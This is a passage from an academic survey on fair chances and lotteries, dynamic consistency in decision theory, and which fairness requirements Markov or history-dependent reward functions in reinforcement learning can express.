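| S: treat both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

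Both families rank the three options in the intuitive order, though the first scores the toss only slightly higher than giving the kidney to A. If the measure used the minimum instead of square roots to calculate the equal equivalent, the first family would score these two options the same, because both would start at 0 and multiplying would keep them at 0.

The families also differ on what to do once the uncertainty is over. Suppose two people end up with the same amount, but one had worse prospects. Under the second family, transferring a little to that person as compensation would be better than leaving the two equal. Under the first, it would be worse. Compensation makes sense if poor prospects are themselves an injustice, but it is harder to defend if a lost chance makes no difference to how well someone's life goes.

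Both families still have the drawbacks of an ex post measure. They rank a drug worth 0.4 to each patient above the toss, even though both patients would prefer the toss. They also make the value of a final distribution depend on more than the distribution itself. In the first family, an outcome in which A has the kidney and B has nothing scores 0.25 if a fair coin decided it and 0.243 if A was certain to win, so calculating the score requires knowing what the hospital would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

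## Whether a fair lottery still binds after the result is known

A coin toss gives two people equal chances only until the coin lands, and whoever tossed it still has to hand over the good afterward. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one indivisible treat for her two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses, and Abby wins. Ben then points out that, by her own preferences, she would do better to toss again. The mother refuses, telling him that he already had his chance.

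Ben has a point. The mother can still give the treat to Abby, give it to Ben or toss a coin, and she thought the toss was best when she first had these options. If only the future matters, she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every later toss, so neither child ever gets the treat.

Repeated tossing would be bad for both children. Suppose 1% of the remaining treat melts during each toss. If the mother tosses once and keeps to the result, each child's expected share at the start is about half of the treat. If she stops after 69 tosses, half of the treat has melted, so each child's expected share at the start is only a quarter. A mother who keeps tossing therefore violates Ex Ante Pareto over the whole sequence, although this is the premise that defenders of fair chances wanted to keep. If she foresees that no toss will settle the matter, she might as well give the treat to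 one child at the start.

### The argument from three premises

The best-known defender of the view that such preferences are irrational is the economist Peter Hammond, who published his argument in 1988 and returned to the subject in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). Bradley and Stefánsson set out a version of the argument with three premises about choices made in stages:

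- Stick to plans: at each later choice, do what the plan chosen at the start requires. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.
- Look only forward: let each choice depend only on what can still happen, and ignore branches that did not occur. They call this consequentialism, though it is narrower than the moral theory of that name.
- Treat equivalent plans alike: if a plan and a one-off choice lead to the same outcome however chance turns out, rank them the same. They call this reduction.

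Each premise is attractive. Someone who abandons a plan without learning anything relevant seems to have planned badly. Nobody can change what has already failed to happen. And it seems odd to care whether a decision comes in one stage or two if the results are the same.

Bradley and Stefánsson show how the premises conflict with a preference for fair chances. Suppose a planner can give a good worth 1 to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or a third person, Grace, gets it. Tossing the coin reduces the good's value to 0.99. A planner who cares enough about spreading chances will prefer the toss. By the third premise, a planner who can decide in stages should plan to toss the coin and give the good to the winner.

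Suppose the coin has landed heads, so that Bobbie has won, but the planner can still give the good to Robbie at its full value. There are no chances left to share out, so an impartial planner who looks only forward would rather give Robbie 1 than Bobbie 0.99. If the coin lands tails, the same comparison holds between Robbie and Grace. The planner therefore abandons the plan whichever way the coin lands, which violates the first premise.

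A planner who satisfies all three premises cannot prefer the toss in the first place. More generally, Hammond showed that premises of this kind imply the independence axiom and, with continuity, require a person to maximise expected utility. He also extended the approach to social decisions, where some further assumptions lead to a utilitarian sum of individual welfare. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, note that inconsistencies over time can arise whenever a process and its outcome differ in fairness.

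### Machina's reply

Machina rejects the second premise. He argues that a risk someone has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. On this view, Ben has had his chance, much as he might have had his turn on a swing. The mother still values equal chances after the toss, but she counts the chance Ben has already had, so she has no reason to give him another.

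Decision theorists call a person who chooses this way resolute, a term from Edward McClennen. A resolute person chooses the best plan for the whole course of events and then carries it out. A sophisticated person predicts what they will want later and chooses a plan they will follow. If the planner in the case of Robbie, Bobbie and Grace is sophisticated and looks only forward, they give the good to Robbie at once, because they know they would ignore the coin. This avoids wasting 0.01, but the planner can then never use a coin to treat people fairly.

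Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people use coins successfully all the time. They argue that a sophisticated planner can also keep to the result. If a fair chance is a benefit in its own right, the planner has already given that benefit to Bobbie and Grace and would take it back by ignoring the toss, so honouring the result is the best choice even after the coin has landed. This reasoning can also satisfy the premise about looking only forward, if the description of an outcome includes the chances people had.

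They answer Ben's argument in a similar way. If the mother tosses again only when Ben loses, his overall chance of getting the treat is 75% and Abby's is 25%, so a second toss would destroy the equality that justified the first. This is a good answer to Ben, who would hardly have asked for another toss if he had won. But it does not apply to a mother who would toss again whoever won, because each child's overall chance would still be 50%. Her mistake is to delay and waste the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation that also covers her, which is that the winner of the toss now owns the good and the loser no longer has any claim to it.

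Considering only future outcomes when choosing is close to applying independence over time, since the choice then can't depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. Hammond's defenders could object that Machina gives too much weight to the past, but someone who values fair chances cares about what would have happened and so has little reason to accept this restriction. Hammond's argument shows what such a person must give up, but it is unlikely to persuade them that they were wrong to value fair chances.

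A harder problem for Machina is to say which past risks count. If they all do, Harsanyi's natural lottery counts too, and the mother could say that each child had a fair chance before birth. Machina therefore needs a limit, such as counting only a draw for this treat between these two children. That limit seems sensible, but it comes from a view about fairness, not from the idea that people consume risks.

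For a coin to give the children equal chances, the mother must decide which child gets heads before she knows how it landed. If someone offers to tell her the result before she decides, she should refuse. Critics sometimes treat this aversion to free information as irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that it follows from using the coin to be fair, so critics who object to it are assuming that fair chances do not matter.

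### Whether rationality requires separability

Independence and the sure-thing principle are both versions of separability, the requirement that what happens in one case should not affect how a person compares their options in another. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines whether people who violate separability do badly by their own standards. Its main example is Frieda, who has the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. She prefers $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But she also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

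Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and Frieda first learns whether the winning ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets nothing. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the remaining eleven tickets. At the start she plans to take the gamble, because she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But if she reaches the choice, she prefers the certain $1 million, so she takes the option she had ranked lower.

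Whether this is irrational depends on Frieda's ends. If she wants the best of the prospects still open to her, she is right to take the $1 million. If she wants the best of the prospects she had at the start, she should keep to her plan and take the gamble. Each view supports only one of the two requirements in Hammond's argument. The paper concludes that someone like Frieda has no reason to satisfy both requirements, and therefore no reason to adopt separable preferences.

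A stronger objection to Frieda is that she would pay a small fee at the start to bind herself to the gamble, because she can predict that she will change her mind. Whichever ticket wins, she then has less money than if she had taken the gamble without paying. This is clearly bad if only outcomes matter to her, but in that case her preferences between gambles are not ends in themselves, and she can rationally act against them. She can skip the fee and still take the gamble when the time comes, without changing her preferences.

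The mother could likewise give a neighbour part of the treat to enforce the toss, but the winner would then get less than if she had kept to the result herself. She can avoid this loss by keeping to the result, which does not require her to stop valuing fair chances.

However, the view that only outcomes matter is awkward for defenders of fair chances. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and can add extra candy without giving anything up, but only if the friend on the left wins. They might refuse because the friends' prospects would then be unequal. The refusal violates State Dominance, since adding the candy makes one outcome better and leaves the other unchanged. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* points out that if equal prospects are an end in themselves, the refusal is not instrumentally irrational. But then almost no other preference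 about lotteries is instrumentally irrational either, including a strong wish for certainty even when it means a worse result.

On the other side of the debate, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility by showing how people who violate them can lose money, and devotes a chapter to the case against resolute choice. The dispute depends largely on whether a person can rationally carry out a plan when they would now prefer to do something else. People often keep promises they would now prefer to break, which suggests that this can be rational. But a promise gives someone else a claim, and Frieda has made no promise. The mother's case is easier to defend because Abby has won something.

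### What people do when they can revise

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people keep to their initial judgements about fair chances. In each task, the subject divided ten lottery tickets between two poor households in Kenya, after a computer had already divided ten others between them. One of the 20 tickets was then chosen at random, and the household that held it received a $10 donation. Subjects saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which household was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

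Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to household A and two to household B. A subject who wants equal chances overall gives A two tickets and B eight, so that each household has ten. The experimenters call this allocation fair ex ante. If the subject first learns that the winning ticket is one of the ten they hand out, the computer's tickets no longer matter. Giving each household five tickets then makes their remaining chances equal, which the experimenters call fair ex post.

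In the main experiment, subjects divided their tickets before the draw. If one of their own tickets won, they got an unexpected chance to revise the division, still without knowing which ticket it was. The most common pattern, in 44.3% of 478 pairs of first and final choices, was to equalise overall chances at first and then switch to an equal split of their own tickets. In another 17.2%, subjects chose equal overall chances and kept to that choice, as Machina's mother does. In the group that had previously made decisions only before the draw, 78.9% of subjects revised at least one choice.

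Switching undermines the original aim. Andreoni and colleagues explain this with a case in which A holds all ten red tickets and the subject gives all ten blue tickets to B. Each household then has a 50% chance. If the winning ticket is blue, the subject divides the blue tickets equally, which gives A half of the chances that had belonged to B. A's overall chance is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

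The first term covers draws where a red ticket wins, and the second covers draws where a blue ticket wins and the subject revises. As with Ben's request for a second toss, the chances become unequal because the subject reopens the decision after only one of the two results.

The last round of the experiment was especially close to the mother's case. The computer gave all ten of its tickets to one household, so a subject who equalised overall chances gave all ten of their own to the other household. If one of the subject's tickets won, the other household had already won. Subjects who had seen only decisions before the draw still revised 67.6% of the choices they could revise in that round.

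Experience made little difference to how often subjects revised their choices. That group's revision rate was 75.8% in the first of the four rounds that allowed revisions, and between about 65% and 68% in the other three. Groups that had earlier made choices after learning whose ticket had won revised 53.1%, 69.4% and 69.8% of the time, and the patterns of revision did not differ significantly between groups. Most subjects also cared about their choices. When the experimenters offered to add ten cents to the prize if a subject gave all their tickets to the household they had favoured less, subjects refused in 75% of cases. Even when the offer was $5, half the original prize, they refused in 47% of cases.

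The researchers tested two explanations. The first is that subjects want equal overall chances before the draw but change their minds afterwards. If so, they should want to prevent themselves from revising, and if asked in advance what to do when their own ticket wins, they should keep their original allocation. The second is that subjects follow a simple rule of dividing equally whatever they are currently deciding about. If so, they should want to remain free to revise, and should plan in advance to split their own tickets equally.

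In a test, 72 subjects chose commitment more often than freedom to revise. But those who had switched most consistently in earlier rounds were the least interested in commitment.

| | Preferred commitment | Preferred freedom to revise |
|---|---|---|
| All choices | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| Subjects who had switched to an equal split both times | 17% | More than 50% |
| Subjects who had never revised | More than 65% | 12% |

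Many of those who chose commitment may just have wanted to avoid answering the same question twice. The planning test supports the simple rule more clearly. When 46 subjects gave instructions in advance, 57% of the instructions divided their own tickets equally and only 16% kept overall chances equal. The figures were 53% and 15% when other subjects revised their choices after learning whose ticket had won. In a final survey, some subjects explained their revisions with answers such as "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that following the simple rule is the most common attitude, although some subjects probably changed their minds.

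These results weaken one argument Diamond's supporters make for fair chances, which is that many people prefer a coin toss to giving a good to one person outright. If most of these people are equalising whatever chances they currently control, they may not care about each person's overall chance, and their reasoning is closer to Ben's than to his mother's. The evidence is limited because the subjects were students deciding for strangers, and nobody had told the households that a particular allocation would stand. People may be more reluctant to reopen a draw after promising everyone that it will be final.

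The same change of attitude could affect public policy, as in Andreoni and colleagues' example of health insurance. Before anyone falls ill, it may seem fair to offer everyone cover at a fair price. Once some uninsured people become ill, it may seem unfair to charge them more. But if insurers must offer sick people the same price, healthy people have less reason to buy insurance early, and the market works less well.

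### Alice and Bob choose a city

In an example from an online discussion of the independence axiom, the chance event is a job offer rather than a coin toss. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They agree to move to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he does not, because Bob already does well in the more likely case.

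Nash welfare, the product of the two people's expected utilities, can produce these choices. Suppose California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the other two cities have the values in the first two rows of the table.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

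Boston is better than Atlanta on its own, but Atlanta is better as a substitute for California. Mixing each city with the same chance of California therefore reverses their order, which violates independence.

The usual objection is a Dutch book, a set of trades that a person accepts one at a time but that together leave them worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob have chosen Atlanta as their second option and then learn that Bob did not get the job. Someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they consider only what can still happen, they prefer Boston and pay. They could have had Boston for free by choosing it as the second option at the start.

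*On The Independence Axiom* describes a version with two payments. The couple starts with Boston as the second option and pays a penny to change it to Atlanta. If Bob does not get the job, they pay another penny to change it back, so they have paid twice to end up where they started. If he gets it, they have paid a penny for a change they never used.

The reply is that Alice and Bob would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta as part of a fair overall plan, and they still consider the plan fair after the job falls through. In the original discussion's terms, they are "updateless", meaning that they act on the policy they chose before learning how things turned out. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point about resolute choice in general, arguing that nobody can exploit people in this way if they never depart from their plan.

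This answers the Dutch book, but Bob may still feel unfairly treated. He gets neither California nor Boston because he might have got California. The reply is easier to accept if he agreed to the plan beforehand. But it is also meant to cover a couple who expected to move to California and never discussed the alternatives. If the job disappears, they might still go to Atlanta, reasoning that they would have chosen it had they thought about it, even though Bob never agreed to that.

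Others in the discussion objected that the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they moved to Boston, and this arrangement might leave both better off than moving to Atlanta. The example assumes that adequate compensation is impossible for such a large decision. The same limit applies to the kidney case, where no payment to the losing patient could replace a transplant.

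### Agents that replan

Many planning programs use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision and values each situation by what can happen from that point on. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, explain that sticking to plans and looking only forward make it possible to find the best decisions this way. An agent that maximises expected return can do both, because its past rewards are the same whatever it does next. It also never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, so it has no reason to toss again.

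An agent that tries to give people fair chances can have the mother's problem. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system ranks options by the minimum of two patients' expected utilities and replans every hour. At nine o'clock it tosses a coin for a kidney, and patient A wins. At ten o'clock, before surgery, giving the kidney to A scores 0 because B gets nothing, while a new toss scores 0.5. The system therefore tosses again, and may keep doing so until the kidney is no longer usable.

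One solution is to have the system store the result of the draw and score its options by each patient's chances at nine o'clock. Giving the kidney to A then scores 0.5, because B had an even chance. If the system would have given B the kidney had B won, a second toss scores only 0.25, because it cuts A's overall chance to 25%. The system has to use the stored result in its scoring, or it will toss again even though A won.

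The other solution is to commit to the whole policy at nine o'clock and carry it out without scoring the options again. A system that learns a complete policy during training and then runs it unchanged does this automatically. The problem returns if another part of the software re-optimizes the policy from the current hour onwards.

Committing to the result of a lottery is risky if circumstances change. If A wins the kidney but develops an infection before surgery, the kidney should probably go to B. The policy therefore needs to specify in advance which new information can change the decision, and it must exclude the result of the draw. Otherwise a system that can reopen the decision for good medical reasons could also reopen it just because B lost.

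## Which fairness requirements a reward function can express

A scheduling system that tosses a coin to decide who gets a kidney has to take the result into account afterwards, or it may toss again. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A Markov reward can express some fairness requirements. Others need a reward that depends on the whole history, and a few of the most discussed ones cannot be written as a reward at all.

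| Fairness requirement | Example | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of returns | Count every patient's benefit equally | A Markov reward |
| Nonlinear function of realised totals | The expected minimum | A reward that depends on the history, but usually no Markov reward |
| Nonlinear function of expected totals | The minimum of the expected utilities, or a guaranteed minimum for one group | Usually no reward, even one that depends on the history |

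A reward function expresses a fairness requirement in a weak sense if the fair policy has the highest expected return, and in a strong sense if the reward ranks every pair of policies as the requirement does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the strong sense. They point out that the weak one is too easy to satisfy, since every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

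### Weighted sums of returns

Suppose patients A and B receive benefits a_t and b_t at step t, and a designer gives them fixed weights w_A and w_B. Because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations,

w_A E[Σ a_t] + w_B E[Σ b_t] = E[Σ (w_A a_t + w_B b_t)].

The right-hand side is the expected return of a single reward, w_A a_t + w_B b_t, which the designer can calculate at each step without a record of earlier steps. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that the same holds when later rewards count for less.

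Fixed weights can favour disadvantaged people. For example, a health programme could count each visit to an enrollee with little schooling as two visits. But the weight would stay at 2 even if those enrollees came to receive far more visits than everyone else, so a sum with fixed weights cannot express a requirement to help whoever is currently behind.

Skalse and Abate prove the converse for any objective that ranks policies using only the stakeholders' expected returns. If some Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards. Ranking policies by the lowest expected return therefore has no equivalent Markov reward, unless the same stakeholder has the lowest return, or ties for it, under every policy, in which case that stakeholder's reward alone produces the ranking. Strict priority, which ranks policies by one stakeholder's return and uses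 another's only to break ties, also has no equivalent except in trivial cases.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's. Their objective treats two policies as equally good if every stakeholder has the same expected return under both, as Harsanyi's 1955 Pareto premise requires. If a single reward expresses that objective, the overall ranking also follows an expected value, which is his other main premise. But Harsanyi's theorem uses every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while theirs needs only the lotteries that policies can produce in one environment, which may have infinitely many histories.

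### Two doughnuts and two children

A robot hands out two identical doughnuts, one after the other, to two children, A and B. Fairness requires that giving one to each child, in either order, is better than giving both to A or both to B.

Suppose a Markov reward function gives a reward of a each time A gets a doughnut and b each time B does. The return is 2a if A gets two doughnuts, 2b if B gets two, and a + b if each gets one. Since a + b is the average of 2a and 2b, it cannot be higher than both, so no values of a and b satisfy the requirement that one doughnut each rank above two for either person.

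Adding a clock does not solve the problem. If the doughnuts arrive on Monday and Tuesday, the reward can have different values on the two days, a₁ and b₁ on Monday and a₂ and b₂ on Tuesday. But then

(a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂).

The left-hand side adds the returns of the two fair allocations, and the right-hand side adds those of the two unfair ones. If both fair allocations had higher returns than both unfair ones, the left-hand side would have to be larger. With the clock, the designer can make one fair allocation the best. A reward of 1 for feeding A on Monday and 1 for feeding B on Tuesday gives that order a return of 2. However, feeding B and then A has a return of 0, and giving A both doughnuts has a return of 1. A partly trained robot would then score better by giving A everything than by using the other fair order.

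*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with the same structure. An agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. Two policies meet this requirement, but any Markov reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal, which take the same action in both states.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. The test calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and uses linear programming to search for rewards that favour the acceptable policies. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward,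 and such sets were more common when their policies differed more from one another. Fair policies can differ a great deal. The two fair plans for the doughnuts, for example, share no action on either day.

The test also requires knowing the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

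A reward with memory solves the doughnut problem. The robot receives a reward of 1 for feeding a child who has not eaten yet and 0 for feeding one who has. Giving each child one doughnut then has a return of 2, in either order, and giving both to the same child has a return of 1.

The robot's policy also needs this memory. A robot that cannot tell the first doughnut from the second, and does not know who has eaten, must give each doughnut to A with the same probability p. It then feeds both children with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it can see who has eaten, it can feed both every time.

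In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain that many learning algorithms handle nonlinear objectives by adding past rewards to the description of the current state. If the state includes the children's totals, the doughnut reward again depends only on the latest step. But this makes the number of states grow very quickly. If ten stakeholders can each have a total from 0 to 9, there are ten billion combinations to track.

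### When the latest step is enough

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories. If these satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each history h a utility u(h). The reward for a new step t after history h can then be the change in utility that the step causes:

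r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added at the end. When an agent adds up these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus the utility at the start.

In the doughnut example, let u be the smaller of the two children's totals. The first doughnut earns a reward of 0, because one child still has nothing. The second earns 1 if it goes to the other child and 0 otherwise. The same construction works for any function of the realised totals, including the product and Fleurbaey's equal equivalent. So every ex post measure that scores histories and averages the scores is an expected return, provided the reward can depend on the whole history.

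This construction gives little practical help by itself. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a real agent or outside observer may not have. They add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference, that identifies when the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

Without discounting, the axiom applies when a coin toss decides which of two histories happens. If an extra step is added to the beginning of one history, the axiom requires that it make no difference which one, because the chance of experiencing the step is one half either way. With a discount factor γ, which may depend on the step, the two probabilities become 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ).

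Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history with t added at the beginning. They also provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

The expected minimum fails this axiom in the doughnut case. Suppose the two histories are "A gets a doughnut" and "B gets a doughnut", and the extra step is another doughnut for A. Adding it to A's history gives an even chance that A gets two doughnuts or B gets one, so one child always has nothing and the expected minimum is 0. Adding it to B's history gives an even chance that both children get a doughnut or only A does, so the expected minimum is 0.5. The axiom requires these lotteries to be equally good. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the first lottery still scores 0 and the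 second still scores more.

The axiom fails because the value of giving A a doughnut depends on what else happens. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) earlier used a related axiom, memorylessness, which requires the ranking of possible futures to be the same whatever has already happened. A fair robot violates memorylessness because it prefers to feed B if A has already eaten, and A if B has.

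A designer may be able to keep records that the agent lacks. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards that depend on the designer's observations. A school with a register of who has eaten could calculate the doughnut reward from the latest register entry, even if the robot saw only the doughnut.

### Expected totals and guaranteed minimums

Letting the reward depend on the history does not help it express a requirement about expected totals. The minimum of the expected utilities ranks the coin toss for the kidney above both of its outcomes. A history-dependent reward cannot produce this ranking, because it still assigns one number to each history, and the expected reward is the average of those numbers.

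A guaranteed minimum leads to a similar problem. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises one expected total while keeping others above or below set limits. Suppose a health programme must maximise total benefit while giving rural patients an expected benefit of at least 4. It can run plan P, Q or R, or choose between them at random.

| Option | Expected total benefit | Expected rural benefit | Meets the guarantee |
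|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Q | 20 | 2 | No |
| R | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| P or R, equally likely | 7 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Q or R, equally likely | 13 | 4 | Yes |

P is better than Q, because Q breaks the guarantee. But mixing each with R reverses the order, because both mixtures meet the guarantee and the one containing Q has a much larger total benefit. This reversal violates independence, so no reward on histories can represent the ranking.

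Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind from two choices between left and right, which give four possible histories. An even mixture of right-left and right-right meets their constraint, but left-left does not, so the mixture is better. When they mix each option evenly with right-right, both resulting mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing left-left is better.

They also argue that constraints can violate continuity. For example, a new plan with a total benefit of 10 and a rural benefit of exactly 4 is better than P, which is better than Q. But mixing the new plan with any chance of Q, however small, breaks the guarantee and makes the mixture worse than P, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as P.

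A guarantee about what rural patients actually receive is easier to express. The programme could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever their total ends below 4. A reward with memory can express this because the penalty depends only on the total they received. The penalty discourages any chance of a shortfall, so it differs from the guarantee on expected benefit, which allows rural patients to receive only 2 half of the time if they receive 6 the other half.

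Bowling and colleagues treat constrained objectives as violating their notion of goals and purposes. This follows from their axioms, so it is not a separate reason to reject guarantees. Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about whether to accept one of these axioms, independence. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence will conclude that constrained objectives are mistaken, while someone who values fair chances will conclude that some reasonable goals cannot be expressed as rewards.

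Other requirements depend on what an agent would do in circumstances that never arise. Suppose a triage system would send every patient from a certain town to the back of the queue, but nobody from that town ever comes. The system produces the same histories as an otherwise identical one without this rule, so no reward can distinguish the two. Skalse and Abate also study tasks that depend on what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to its starting point, and prove that Markov rewards usually cannot express these either.

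### When to apply the welfare function

The three criteria of multi-objective learning differ in what can express them. SER is the ex ante measure, ESR is the ex post measure, and RSR scores each step separately. In the formulas, W is the welfare function and R_t is the list of stakeholders' rewards at step t.

| Criterion | Formula | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | W(E[Σ R_t]) | Usually no reward on histories |
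| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[W(Σ R_t)] | A reward that depends on the history |
| Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) | E[Σ W(R_t)] | A Markov reward |

If W is a weighted sum, the three formulas are equal and a Markov reward can express them all. Otherwise, the best policy can differ between them. RSR needs no memory even when W is nonlinear, because W(R_t) is a reward for the latest step. But it measures fairness within each step, not over the whole history.

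An example from Roijers and colleagues, in which W is the minimum, shows the difference. Two people start with totals of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), which are equally likely, and an agent can then add (4, 4) or (0, 5).

| Policy | Final totals | Minimum of the expected totals (SER) | Expected minimum (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add (4, 4) | (9, 4) or (7, 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always add (0, 5) | (5, 5) or (3, 8) | 4 | 4 |
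| Add (0, 5) only after (5, 0) | (5, 5) or (7, 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Add (0, 5) only after (3, 3) | (9, 4) or (3, 8) | 6 | 3.5 |

ESR ranks the third policy highest, which uses (0, 5) to help the person who is behind. SER also gives its highest score to the fourth policy, even though that policy makes both outcomes unequal, because the inequalities cancel out on average. RSR always scores adding (4, 4) higher than adding (0, 5), because the minimum of (0, 5) is 0 whatever happened before.

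Mertens and colleagues compare the criteria in a simulation where three workers share three tasks involving toxic substances for 30 days. The RSR schedule is based only on daily doses and mostly leaves workers on the tasks that suit their skill. The ESR schedule moves workers between tasks to keep everyone's monthly dose near the limit. The SER schedule protects the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third, partly because the measure of harm flattens at high doses, so extra exposure adds little to it once a worker is far above the limit. How egalitarian an ex ante measure is therefore depends on the welfare function it uses.

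### What other kinds of objective add

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The main comparison covers stationary policies, which depend only on the current state.

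Rewards on whole histories and ESR objectives with an arbitrary function W are provably equally expressive. Any ESR objective can be written as a reward on whole histories, because applying W to the final totals gives a number for each history. Conversely, rewards can be chosen so that every history has a different return. The return then determines the history, so W can assign each history any value. The proof needs unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has.

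SER objectives can express even more. For example, an SER objective can require a particular history to have a probability of at least 50% without favouring any higher probability. In the kidney case, it could require that B get at least an even chance. A reward on histories cannot do this, because if it favours B getting the kidney at all, it favours raising B's chance to 100%.

SER can express every ESR objective because Subramani and colleagues let the designer use as many reward functions as there are possible transitions, meaning combinations of a state, an action and the next state. The list of expected returns then records how often each transition occurs, which for a stationary policy determines the whole lottery over histories. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions would need 100,000 reward functions. With only one return per patient, no function of the list can separate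 the coin toss from the gamble that treats both patients or neither, since both give expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5).

When policies have memory, even a complete record of how often each transition occurs may not show which policy is fairer. Suppose the robot gives a doughnut to one of two children on each of two days. It can toss a coin each day, or toss once and give the second doughnut to the other child. Under both policies, each child has an even chance of getting the doughnut on each day, so every transition is equally frequent. But only the daily tosses can leave a child with nothing, which happens half the time.

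A reward machine is a more practical way to add memory. It combines ordinary rewards with a small set of internal states that change as events happen. For the doughnuts, three internal states are enough: nobody has eaten, A has eaten, and B has eaten. But a reward machine still adds up rewards within each history, so it cannot make the coin toss for the kidney better than both of its outcomes.

Regularised reinforcement learning can favour the coin toss because it adjusts the reward at each step by a function of the probabilities the policy gives to its actions. If p is the probability of choosing A, a bonus of 0.4p(1 − p) makes an even draw the best policy. This resembles Broome's idea of including fair treatment in the outcome, but the bonus rewards randomness in the system's own choices rather than fairness. Subramani and colleagues define the adjustment with the same function in every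 state, so a system would earn the same bonus for choosing randomly between two operating theatres. It would earn nothing for a fair lottery that someone else had run.

### Whether the right weights are enough

A defender of ordinary rewards can accept all these results but doubt that they matter much in practice, because a designer usually wants a fair policy, not a correct ranking of every policy. For many welfare functions, some weighted sum makes the fair policy optimal.

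The argument applies to any W that never ranks an average of two lists below both of them, a property called quasi-concavity. Every concave W has this property, and so does the product of people's utilities. If an agent can choose between two policies at random at the start, it can achieve any average of their expected returns. The achievable lists therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The lists that W ranks above the best achievable one also form a convex set, and the two sets do not overlap. A straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two stakeholders, can therefore separate them, and its slope gives weights under which the best list has the highest achievable weighted sum.

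Roijers and colleagues support this reply with a related result. A policy is efficient if no other policy raises one stakeholder's expected return without lowering another's. A designer can match the expected returns of any efficient policy by randomly mixing deterministic policies, each of which is optimal for some weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected returns.

The reply works well when one deterministic policy is the fairest. Suppose the hospital can give both patients a drug worth 0.6 to each, instead of giving one of them the kidney. With equal weights, the drug has an expected return of 1.2 and the kidney has 1 whoever gets it, so an ordinary reward favours the drug.

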